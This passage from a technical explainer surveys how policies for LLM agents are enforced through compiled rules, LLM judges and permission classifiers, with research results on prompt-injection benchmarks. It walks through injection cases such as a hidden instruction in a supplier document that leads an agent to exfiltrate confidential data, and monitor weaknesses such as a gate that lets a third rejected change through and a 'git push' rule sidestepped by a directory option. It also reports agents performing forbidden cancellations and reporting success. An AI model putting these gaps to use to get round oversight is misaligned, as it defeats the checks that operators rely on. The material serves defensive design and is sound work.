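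Test cases of $75.00, $75.01 and a missing amount would catch the most likely coding mistakes. They would not show whether the shop meant $75 per refund or $75 per order, so somebody has to choose one reading, which the engine will then apply to everyone. The rule above allows two $60 refunds on the same order. A limit per order would need a rule that adds up earlier refunds, using figures from the payment system and not from the agent.

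### Guard code from a company's policy

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system from IBM Research that turns a policy document into ordinary program code. It does this in two stages before the agent runs.

In the first stage, a model reads the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and lists the requirements for each tool. For an airline's cancellation tool, for example, the requirements cover which bookings are eligible and asking the customer to confirm. The model records the passages that support each requirement and writes example requests, some that comply with it and some that violate it. It also sets aside requirements that code could not check from the tool call, the conversation or the company's data, and explains why, so that an expert can review them.

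In the second stage, a model turns the invented requests into automated tests and writes a guard function for each tool. If the code fails a test, the model receives the error and revises the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. At run time, the guard executes just before the tool. If it finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to change its plan.

If the model misreads the policy in the first stage, its tests will repeat the mistake and the code will pass them. The researchers therefore wrote 61 separate tests by hand. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average when people had matched the requirements to the tools, and 75% when GPT-4o had done the matching. A company could not rely on such guards without correcting them. Newer models may do better. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that 16 airline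 rules written in a single model call passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

GPT-4o also missed about a quarter of the relevant passages in the airline's policy, and its matching got worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. They consider omissions more serious than wrong matches, because an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. Their review screen therefore shows the parts of the document that no requirement covers.

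Even these imperfect guards helped. The researchers ran an agent ten times on each of 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts without guards and 68.5% with them. The number of tasks on which all ten attempts succeeded rose from five to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised it only from five to six.

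ToolGuard is now part of Langflow, a program for building agents. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes one mode that generates guard code from written policies and another that reuses existing code. The developer can read and edit the code before switching it on. For the shop, reusing the code makes the verdicts repeatable. Regenerating it after each small policy change could alter rules that nobody meant to change.

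### Rules about what led to an action

Some policies depend on where an action's contents came from. An agent may be allowed to email a summary of a public document, but not a summary that includes material from a confidential file. The email function and its arguments look the same in both cases.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FORGE, a system first circulated as PCAS. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The policy is a set of Datalog rules that can follow these links through any number of steps. Before an action takes effect, FORGE evaluates the rules on the action, the chain of events behind it and the user's identity. A rule that denies the action overrides any rule that allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE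 uses a default that the operator has chosen.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The agent follows the instruction, reads a confidential file and prepares the email. A rule then blocks the email because it is going outside the company and depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, so the engine doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack.

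Dependencies also let a rule check the order of events. Another example rule lets a coding agent publish its changes only if a security scan has passed since its last edit.

The graph can overstate influence because it links each of the model's responses to every message in its context, including ones that made no difference, so some harmless actions will look tainted. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, one FORGE policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The baseline agent already received repeated reminders of the user's request.

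Datalog suits this job because evaluating its rules on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives the same result. In the researchers' customer-service tests, the median check took less than a millisecond. The researchers guarantee that no forbidden action takes effect if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee covers the policy as written in Datalog, which may differ from what the company meant.

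### When blocking a call helps the agent

Stricter checks made agents less useful on AgentDojo, but in customer service they sometimes make agents more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays the customer and the agent must follow a company's written policy. In the benchmark's airline tasks, many functions accept any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. The agent can cancel a booking that isn't eligible for cancellation, receive no error and report success. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

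The researchers wrote four fixed checks by hand. One blocks cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules don't permit, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers. The other two cover baggage charges and changes to records the agent hasn't read. When a check blocks a call, the database stays unchanged, and the agent learns the reason and can try something else.

Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a check blocked something. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from a single experiment with a wide margin of error.

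The four checks were all deterministic, but their quality varied. The cancellation check produced nearly all of the gain, and all 161 of its refusals were justified, compared with only 5% for another check. The checks added little in the benchmark's retail section, where the shop's own functions already reject many forbidden requests. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids needless refusals, but a company that wants a crash to block the call would have to change that.

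Palumbo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with three stronger models. Across 600 airline runs with FORGE and 600 without, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. In retail it rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. The airline gain came mostly from the combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked at least one call. Success there rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while it stayed at 84.8% elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. Yu and colleagues cite a much larger gain for FORGE, from 58% to 98%, but it covers only six selected tasks, while the newer figures cover all 164 airline and retail tasks.

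People wrote the rules in both of these experiments, so the results show what good rules can do but not how well a model writes them. Yu and colleagues tested rules that a model wrote. A separate hand-written checker found that, without rules, 66.3% of the airline agent's booking changes violated the policy. With ten model-written rules, 2.6% did. The gate refused 226 attempted changes, so the agent made only a third as many, but it completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%. With 16 hand-written rules it completed 42.8%, so there was no sign that the model's rules were worse. In retail, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and task success hardly changed.

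### Rules and judges on the same cases

The same team compared its gate with a judge, modelled on *PolicyGuard* (2026), that reads the whole conversation before each change. Airline tasks succeeded 47.2% of the time with the judge and 47.6% with the gate. But the judge needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the average conversation took 74% longer. When a locally hosted model acted as the judge, all five attempts succeeded on 16% of tasks, half the share with the gate.

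Ravindran and Deochake (2026) made a more direct comparison in *ToolGuardian*. They built three versions of the step that decides whether an agent may use a tool. The first uses formal logic rules, the second uses hand-written scores and thresholds, and the third asks a language model. All three received the same structured facts, such as whether a tool had read sensitive data or was about to contact an outside server. Each version decided all 20 test scenarios correctly.

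Every method scored perfectly, so the test can't show which is most accurate. It does suggest that the decision is easy once something has turned the evidence into clear facts. In that case, the logic rules are the natural choice because they are repeatable and an auditor can trace each step. Collecting the right facts was harder. When the logic rules had to decide which of 16 tools to admit, they got at most 14 right (88%). Adding evidence from the tools' source code revealed more dangerous behaviour but also led the rules to block more harmless tools.

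### Translation errors that repeat

A rule engine applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. If the model translates "at most $75" as "less than $75", the engine will deny every refund request for a kettle that cost exactly $75. As with a mistake in a verdict cache, correcting the rule once fixes every later verdict, but somebody has to notice the error first.

Palumbo and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by having a model translate the airline policy five times. As a safeguard, their procedure numbers the requirements and links each one to at least one rule. A model then describes each rule in plain language without seeing the original requirement, and compares its description with the source. Finally, the rules are revised until they agree with a language model judge on a set of recorded decisions.

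All five translations passed, but they behaved differently on three new tasks. Two matched the hand-written policy, which succeeded in all 15 runs. The worst succeeded in ten runs and failed one task all five times. Most of the failures occurred because the rules required every customer to cite illness or bad weather to cancel, when the airline requires such a reason only from customers relying on travel insurance.

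The check against recorded decisions missed this because the recordings contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had labelled all of them violations. A rule that refused every cancellation would have matched all three labels. The same model also served as translator and judge, so if it misread something the same way in both roles, the check would not have shown a disagreement.

Yu and colleagues catalogued simpler faults, many of which make a rule impossible to satisfy. For example, a model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could get past that point. Their compiler uses ordinary code to look for such faults, including rules that block the only tool that could lift the block and rules that read an argument the tool doesn't have. These checks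 repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. In a separate test without any checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work.

Other faults appear only when the rules are applied to real cases. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed this, writing a rule that banned payment requests for overdue bills. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

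Analysis tools for established policy languages can also find some of these problems. Cedar is Amazon's language for access policies. According to Yu and colleagues, Mondl and colleagues have a model write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, then run Cedar's analyser on the draft to find rules that have no effect or conflict with each other. Such an analyser would not detect that the model had written $57 instead of $75, because the wrong limit would not make the policy inconsistent.

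Hand-written rules can contain the same errors as rules written by a model. The airline forbids customers with the cheapest tickets to change flights but lets them upgrade their cabin, and one function handles both kinds of change. The compiled rule blocked every use of that function for those tickets, including upgrades. The researchers' hand-written checker contained the same mistake, so comparing the two did not reveal it. They found it when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the refusals against the full policy. This judge was useful because it made different mistakes, but it was far from reliable. In an earlier audit, 30 of its 77 disagreements with the checker were errors about facts in the record.

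Some disagreements are about what the policy means. The airline's agents must get a "yes" before changing a booking, but the policy can be read as requiring one "yes" for each change or one for a whole list of changes. Violations made up 66.3% of the unguarded agent's changes under the first reading and 36.8% under the second. A compiled rule applies one reading to every customer. A company should choose that reading itself, because otherwise the model chooses it without anyone noticing.

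### Clauses that never become rules

Compiling a policy into code can also leave out clauses. Yu and colleagues' compiler extracted rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 sections of the retail policy. More than half of the retail violations that still got through were of two clauses that no compiled rule covered. One limits where the shop may send a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for an identical one. Code could check both clauses, but the compiler failed to translate them.

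Other clauses don't suit code at all. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents 45 rules for 43 tools, covering all three sections of τ²-bench. A model drafted the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and people then corrected them by hand. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls could enforce. Such a check can't enforce a rule about the tone of a reply or catch an agent's failure to act. If the shop's agent ignores a customer who is owed a refund, there is no tool call to block.

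Vague terms are harder to handle, because a model can always write some code for them, even if the code doesn't capture what they mean. Yu and colleagues needed a rule that lets a bank's agent make only the changes a customer has requested. Their code counts most changes as requested if the customer's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay", and counts any payment to a known recipient as requested. The code gives repeatable verdicts, but in 8 of 288 attacks it allowed a payment that the agent made in response to a hidden instruction, because the customer had paid the recipient before.

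Palumbo and colleagues had similar trouble recognising a customer's reason for cancelling. One simulated customer used a phrase that matched neither the model's patterns nor the hand-written ones. The hand-written policy still gave the right verdict because it had other ways to allow a cancellation.

A model asked to compile the shop's defect condition could likewise produce a list of words such as "leaks" and "cracked", which would have the same weaknesses as Databricks' keyword ban. It would be more accurate for the compiler to flag the clause as having no exact translation, as ToolGuard does when it sets a requirement aside.

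### Checking a record instead of a claim

Some clauses seem to need interpretation only because the system takes its evidence from a conversation. In Google Cloud's marketing example, the policy engine accepts the user's statement that a vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget. Without that statement, the engine finds no approval and blocks the call. The allowed call also includes the vice-president's email address in an "approval" field, but the agent filled in that field from the user's message.

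A better judge would still have only the user's word, but a company can record what its managers approve. The rule could require an entry in the approvals system that names this campaign, covers at least $50,000, and comes from someone listed in the staff directory as the requester's manager. Code can check all of this, and nothing the user types will change the result.

Palumbo and colleagues built a gate of this kind for an assistant that handles both internal projects and outside clients. Before the assistant releases project data to a client, a rule checks for a recorded result from an approval tool. That result exists only if a vice-president has agreed, so rephrasing the request doesn't get around the rule. The rule searches the result for the word "approved", which would also match "not approved", so it relies on the tool recording nothing after a refusal. The rule also doesn't name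 a particular project. A company copying the design should have the tool return a fixed code and tie each approval to one action.

The right source depends on who has the authority to settle the question. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. That works for a customer's consent, because customers can speak for themselves, but it would not work for the marketing campaign, where the user is reporting somebody else's decision. FORGE's airline rules make this distinction for compensation. The customer has to ask for it, but the delay or cancellation must appear in the airline's records.

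Even a genuine approval can be out of date. If the user rewrites the campaign after the manager approves it, somebody has to decide whether it is still the same campaign. The company can avoid that decision by storing a hash of the approved brief and requiring a new approval after any change, but then the manager must approve the brief again even if the user only corrects a spelling mistake.

The shop can check much of its refund policy against records, such as the price, the purchase date and earlier refunds. It has no record of whether a kettle leaks. It could ask the customer to return the kettle and have an employee inspect it and record the result, which a rule could then look up. For a $60 kettle, the postage and the employee's time might cost more than an occasional wrong refund, so the shop may prefer to let a judge read the complaint.

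## Using a judge inside limits set by fixed rules

If the shop lets a judge read the complaint, fixed rules can still limit the damage when the judge is wrong. How much depends on what the judge's answer can do. A "yes" may meet one of several conditions, supply a fact that the rules take into account, grant a new permission, or decide a case that the rules leave open.

The request to refund the leaking $60 kettle can illustrate each of these arrangements. In this example, the shop's code always enforces four limits: a refund may not exceed $75, it may not exceed the price paid, each order gets at most one refund, and the money goes back to the card that paid for the order.

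### Requiring both the rules and the judge to allow

In the simplest arrangement, code checks the limits first. If the request passes, the judge receives the complaint and a product description and checks whether the complaint describes a defect. The refund goes ahead only if both checks pass.

Let R be the set of requests that the rules permit, and J the set that the judge would allow on a particular occasion. The system then permits:

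P = R ∩ J

J can change from one run to the next, so P can too. But P never contains a request outside R. If the agent asks for $89, the verdict is "deny" on every run, whatever the judge concludes about the complaint. The $60 refund is inside R, so its verdict depends on the judge and may vary.

An auditor can therefore work out the worst outcome without knowing anything about the judge. If an attacker gets the judge to answer "yes" to everything, a customer who dislikes her kettle's colour gets a single refund of what she paid, to her own card. The limits don't help the woman with the leaking kettle, who gets nothing if the judge wrongly answers "no".

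The shop should also limit total refunds. If it sold 2,000 kettles at $60 last month, R contains $120,000 of possible refunds. A cap of $1,500 a day would slow the losses, but on a day when fraud used up the cap, customers with defective kettles would have to wait.

### Sapien: narrow questions inside a generated policy

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to general-purpose agents, for which no fixed list of allowed actions works well. For example, an agent should send money when the user asks it to refund somebody, but not when the user only wants a summary of the inbox. Their system, built at Google, has a language model write a separate policy for each task.

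A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. Its notation extends regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. A policy can require one call to come before another, offer a choice between calls, let a call repeat, or let the steps of two sub-tasks interleave. It can also save the result of a call and compare the arguments of later calls with it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy can make the agent read the list of invoices first, then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list.

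Code can't check everything a user asks for. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file of notes and email the summary to Alice. Code can check which file the agent reads, who receives the email and how many emails are sent, but not whether the summary is faithful to the notes. The policy can ask a judge that yes-or-no question, showing it only the notes and the draft. Instructions hidden in the notes might trick the judge into approving a false summary, but the fixed rules would still limit the agent to sending one email, to Alice.

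In Sapien, the model that writes the policy sees the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no emails or web pages, so an attacker's text can't loosen the limits. The exception is a request such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list", where the user lets the contents of a web page determine part of the task. Sapien then leaves a gap in the policy, which the model fills after the agent fetches the page, so anyone who can edit the page can add permissions.

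To measure the protection from the fixed limits alone, the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and that the judge answered "yes" to every question. They checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on which model wrote the policies. A plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. For Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, the researchers designed attacks that misuse the tools each task needs. Sapien ruled out 65% of these 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32%.

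The limits prevented few legitimate tasks. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, they completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien, down from 45 without it. Rules and judges both caused false denials. One rule looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". In another task, a judge denied an update to a rent "standing order" because the system had stored it as a one-time payment.

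### Repeatable enforcement of a policy that may change

Once Sapien has a policy, enforcement is repeatable except when it involves asking the judge a question. The code always returns the same verdict for the same policy, earlier calls and results, and proposed call, and it takes less than a millisecond.

Generating the policy is not repeatable in this sense. For each task, a model drafts a policy, criticises the draft and revises it, and nobody reviews the result before use. The same request could get different limits if it were run again. On the same 20 Toolathlon tasks, policies written by Claude Opus 5 ruled out 85% of 40 attacks, while those written by Claude Sonnet 5 ruled out 62.5%. Two drafts by the same model would probably differ less, but the guarantee that P stays inside R applies only to one generated policy at a time, and R can change from task to task.

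The shop's refund rules are the same for everyone, so it can compile and review one policy in advance instead of writing a new one for each complaint. This would also save time. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without, and writing the policy took 148 seconds. On AgentDojo's shorter tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. The questions to the judge added only 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task.

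### Turning the complaint into fixed values

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses code and a language model to fill in a form. Each field has a short list of possible values, and a rule engine decides from the completed form. Code fills in what it can read directly, such as whether the task permits the tool. The model fills in fields that require interpretation, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted document.

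For the kettle, code would record whether the amount is within the limits, whether the card is the right one and whether the order has already had a refund. The model would read the complaint and set a "defect" field to "yes", "no" or "unclear". If the other fields are acceptable, the rules would allow the refund for "yes", deny it for "no" and refer the case to an employee for "unclear".

This form has only 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, so software can check all of them before the shop installs the rules. ActGov does this for larger forms with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. Z3 looks for a combination that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids, and the rules go into use only if it finds none. This proves that the rules block every combination the requirement forbids, but the values the model chooses can still be wrong or change between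 runs, like the annotators' answers in Microsoft's specification.

The model can't widen the agent's permissions if the values it supplies only add conditions to the fixed limits, as the "defect" field does. But if the shop adds a "dangerous" field that raises the limit to $300 for products that could injure someone, one wrong value quadruples what the agent can pay. The shop can look for such effects by keeping the code's values fixed, trying every value the model could supply, and noting the most permissive result.

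Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft the rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them, and then tested the rules on new pairings of tasks with hidden attacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without protection. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. ActGov's effect on task completion varied by model. On AgentDyn without attacks, an agent using Qwen3.6-Flash completed 66.7% of tasks with or without ActGov, but the completion rate of one using DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 76.7% to 60% with ActGov.

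The rules were far too strict on unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the DeepSeek agent completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, but that is expected of any system that denies nearly everything.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar gate with a weaker limit. Code checks the records, a small model gives probabilities for fixed questions about the conversation, and a rule combines the answers. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The airline results were mixed. But after the gate rejects two proposed changes to the records in a row, it lets the next one through unchecked. If the shop used this gate, an agent that kept asking for an $89 refund would get it on the third request, even though code had found the violation in the first two.

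### Letting the judge grant a missing permission

Rules written in advance can omit a step that the task needs. In *ToolFence*, a model first turns the user's request into permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, where its sensitive arguments must come from, and how often the agent may use it. If the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, a separate judge reviews the call with its exact arguments and decides whether the task requires it. An approval creates a permission limited to those arguments and a set number of uses. The agent must then propose the call again, and a rule-based monitor checks it against the new permission.

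The shop could start its agent with permission to look up orders but not to pay refunds. After reading the complaint about the leak, the judge would permit one refund of $60 to the card that paid for the order. If the agent then tried to pay $75, or to pay $60 twice, the monitor would stop it.

But the monitor enforces whatever the judge granted. If the judge mistakenly granted $600, the monitor would allow it. The shop therefore needs fixed limits on the grants themselves. If no grant can exceed the four limits, the judge again chooses only within R.

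The researchers tested how specific a permission has to be, using actions from AgentDojo's banking tasks and additional violations they constructed. Permissions that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised proposals. Restricting the source of the arguments reduced this to 85%, restricting the stage of the task to 45%, and limiting the number of uses to 6%. The size of each reduction depends partly on how many violations of each kind the researchers included. The five proposals that still got through came from one task, in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

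They also tested the system with parts removed one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model and attacks hidden in tool results and the agent's memory.

| Configuration | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge reviews every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
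| ToolFence without new grants | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| ToolFence without checks on arguments | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without reusable rules | 44.3% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 2.4× |

Letting the judge add permissions raised the completion rate by 8.5 points and the attack rate by only 0.3 points. Most of the protection against attacks came from the checks on arguments. Longer tasks were harder to protect. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 20% to 38% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. Some attackers spread their instructions over several records until a harmful step looked necessary, and the judge then granted too broad a permission.

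The reusable rules in the last row reduce the number of judge calls by storing the form of a grant without its values. For example, a rule might cover any payment whose amount and recipient both come from the user's request. When a later user asks for a payment of the same form, the monitor checks where the new amount and recipient came from instead of consulting the judge.

Reusing a stored approval works when the question is where the values came from, but not for refunds. A stored form such as "a refund whose amount and card both come from the order record" would allow every later refund, whatever the customer's reason, just as a cache key that omits the complaint would. The judge would have to read each new complaint, and only its approval of the payment's form could be reused.

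### Leaving only the unclear cases to the judge

Many actions are so clearly harmless or harmful that they don't need a judge. *CARE* (2026) gives each command that an agent wants to run on a computer a risk score. Code allows commands with low scores and denies those with high scores. It also denies commands with middle scores if the static evidence against them is strong enough, and sends the other middle-scoring commands to a judge that denies when it is unsure.

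Yang used the judge more broadly in AgentTrust, having it review every action that the rules hadn't blocked. The judge cut missed dangerous actions by a factor of about ten, but it also blocked more harmless ones. Yang suggests consulting it only where the rules' verdict is uncertain.

In the shop, code would deny any refund outside the four limits. It would allow a refund within them without a judge if an employee had already inspected the kettle and recorded a fault. The woman with the leaking kettle hasn't sent it back, so her request would go to the judge, which could allow it, deny it or pass it to an employee.

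Coding agents already use this arrangement on a large scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most of the permission prompts in its coding agent. The program first applies the user's rules, and deny rules take precedence over allow rules. It then approves most file reads and most edits inside the project. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests. If no verdict arrives, the program denies the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

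The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and removes tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

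*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, and a reviewing model decides on requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". In their illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer does see relevant tool results, so it has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier but is more exposed to hostile text.

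Anthropic's first published error rates show a trade-off between false denials and false permissions. The classifier's fast, one-word first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. Blocked actions then get a second, reasoned check, which reduced false denials to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of actions allowed despite exceeding the user's authorisation from 6.6% to 17%. Only 52 such actions were tested, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the code's shared history.

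In a separate test, a company hired by Anthropic attacked each model 720 times with instructions hidden in web pages and tool results. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without Codex's reviewer and 5.83% with it. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier added.

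Sending doubtful cases to people is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among ordinary ones. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their files weren't at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so the gap may be smaller in real work. But a shop that sends every unclear complaint to one employee could have the same problem as that employee tires.

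### The same judge in each arrangement

An example shows how much the arrangement matters when the judge stays the same. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests in a month, and the four limits rule out 100. Of the remaining 900 complaints, 600 describe a defect and 300 don't. The judge wrongly denies 3% of the 600 and wrongly allows 4% of the 300.

For the version in which the judge fills in a form, we assume that it marks 60 complaints as "unclear", including half of those it would otherwise get wrong, and that an employee decides all 60 correctly. The tiered version allows any refund under $15 without calling the judge, and a third of the refunds in each group are under $15.

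| Arrangement | Judge calls | Cases for an employee | False allows | False denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and judge must both allow | 900 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Judge fills in a form, rules decide | 900 | 60 | 6 | 9 |
| Judge grants each refund separately | 900 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Judge's first grant becomes a reusable rule | 1 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Rules allow refunds under $15, judge decides the rest | 600 | 0 | 108 | 12 |

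The form does better only because an employee decides the unclear cases, and the shop could have an employee do the same in the other arrangements. Granting each refund separately gives the same verdicts as requiring both to allow it, as long as the four limits also apply to grants.

The tiered version would cost the shop more than it saves. At the price and speed that Joos and Pradel measured, 900 judge calls would cost about 43 cents, and each customer would wait about three seconds. Skipping 300 of those calls saves 14 cents but causes 96 more unjustified refunds, worth up to $15 each. The shop might still accept this to please its customers. A rule that relied on an employee's inspection record would save judge calls without adding these errors, because the record is evidence of a defect and a low price is not. Coding agents benefit more from tiers, because most of their actions are reads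 and edits that rules can safely allow.

### Whether a judge should only be able to narrow permission

Tiffany and colleagues argue that their judge is acceptable because it can only narrow what the policy permits. An attacker who fools the judge still can't take an action that the fixed rules forbid. Rounding errors, model updates and changes of wording may also alter the judge's answer, but they can't cause it to allow a forbidden action either.

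A judge that can grant extra permissions is more useful when the rules are incomplete, as ToolFence's completion rates show, but it is also a more valuable target for attackers. If nothing limits what it can grant, the worst outcome depends on the judge.

The distinction is less clear when rules leave only some cases to the judge. Its "yes" allows an action that would otherwise have waited for a person, so in that sense it adds permission. Let A be the requests that the rules allow outright and M those they leave to the judge. The system permits:

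P = A ∪ (M ∩ J)

This set can never extend beyond A and M together, so a deciding judge can still have a fixed limit, provided its answers can't move a request the rules had denied into M. The worst case depends on whether the judge can change the outer limit, regardless of whether the shop calls its answer a permission or a veto. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) applies the same principle to the agent's own model in a pattern called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model suggests each action, and a rule blocks any action that the program has not granted for the task.

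An instruction to the judge does not create a fixed limit, however strict it sounds. Claude Code lets organisations write "hard deny" rules in plain language, which the classifier must apply whatever the user says, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action falls under the rule. For actions that must never run, Anthropic therefore recommends ordinary deny rules, which Claude Code enforces before the classifier sees the action.

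### When the limits leave the main decision to the judge

One objection is that rules broad enough for useful work also permit much of the harm. In one of Sapien's test tasks, an agent had to write a summary of interview feedback to a file, and the attacker tried to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. Because the task requires writing that file, a rule about tools and file names can't separate the honest summary from the false one. Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien's rules failed to exclude, 84% depended on meaning in this way.

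Users also write very broad rules to avoid interruptions. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command to a general interpreter such as Python, which can do almost as much. These broad rules are repeatable but offer almost no protection. Auto mode suspends them so that the classifier reviews the commands.

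Even narrow rules can cover too many actions or too few. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing a particular command may also allow a destructive option that the rule's author hadn't considered. A rule that requires the user's approval for any command starting with "git push" misses the same operation if the agent puts a directory option between the two words. An organisation can send every shell command to the classifier instead, but then each command must wait for a verdict.

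The objection applies to the refund policy too. Of the 1,000 requests in the invented month, the limits settle 100, and the judge decides whether the other 900 are refunded. The limits keep the cost of each mistake to $75 or less, which a shop can budget for, but they don't make the defect check any more repeatable or accurate. If the agent were sending out medical records, a single wrong "yes" could do serious harm, and limiting the number of records would not make that acceptable.

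Companies can sometimes tighten the limits by changing the tool instead of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues point out that code can easily check calls to a payment function that takes a recipient and an amount, but not calls to a function that runs any program the agent writes. The shop could replace its payment function with one that accepts only an order number and looks up the amount and card in the shop's records. The agent could not then enter a wrong amount or card, and the judge would only have to decide whether the kettle leaks.

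## Recording, replaying and testing a judge's verdicts

Suppose the judge refuses the refund for the leaking kettle, and the customer disputes the decision three months later. An auditor may want proof of what the system decided, a way to recompute the verdict, or the reason for it. Each requires different evidence, and the shop can have one kind without the others.

With a complete log, the shop can prove that its judge received a particular complaint and answered "no defect", even if the judge would answer "defect" to the same complaint tomorrow. Similarly, a bank can prove that an employee approved a loan last March without showing that the same employee would approve it today.

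### What to record for each refund

The table shows a record for a successful request about the leaking kettle, with invented values.

| Field | Example | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Decision 48,213, 3 December 2026, 14:02:11 | The order of decisions, and whether any are missing |
| Proposed tool call | Refund $60 on order 7731 | What the agent asked for |
| Exact input to the judge | The full text, including the complaint in the customer's words | What evidence the judge had |
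| Policy and prompt versions | Policy 12, judge prompt 5, with a hash of each | Which rules were in force |
| Model | The full pinned model ID, or a hash of the weights if the shop runs the model itself | Which judge answered |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning level, serving software, type of GPU | Whether a rerun uses the same set-up |
| Raw output | Everything the judge returned, with probabilities if available | Whether the software read the answer correctly |
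| Parsed verdict | Defect: yes | What the software passed to the rules |
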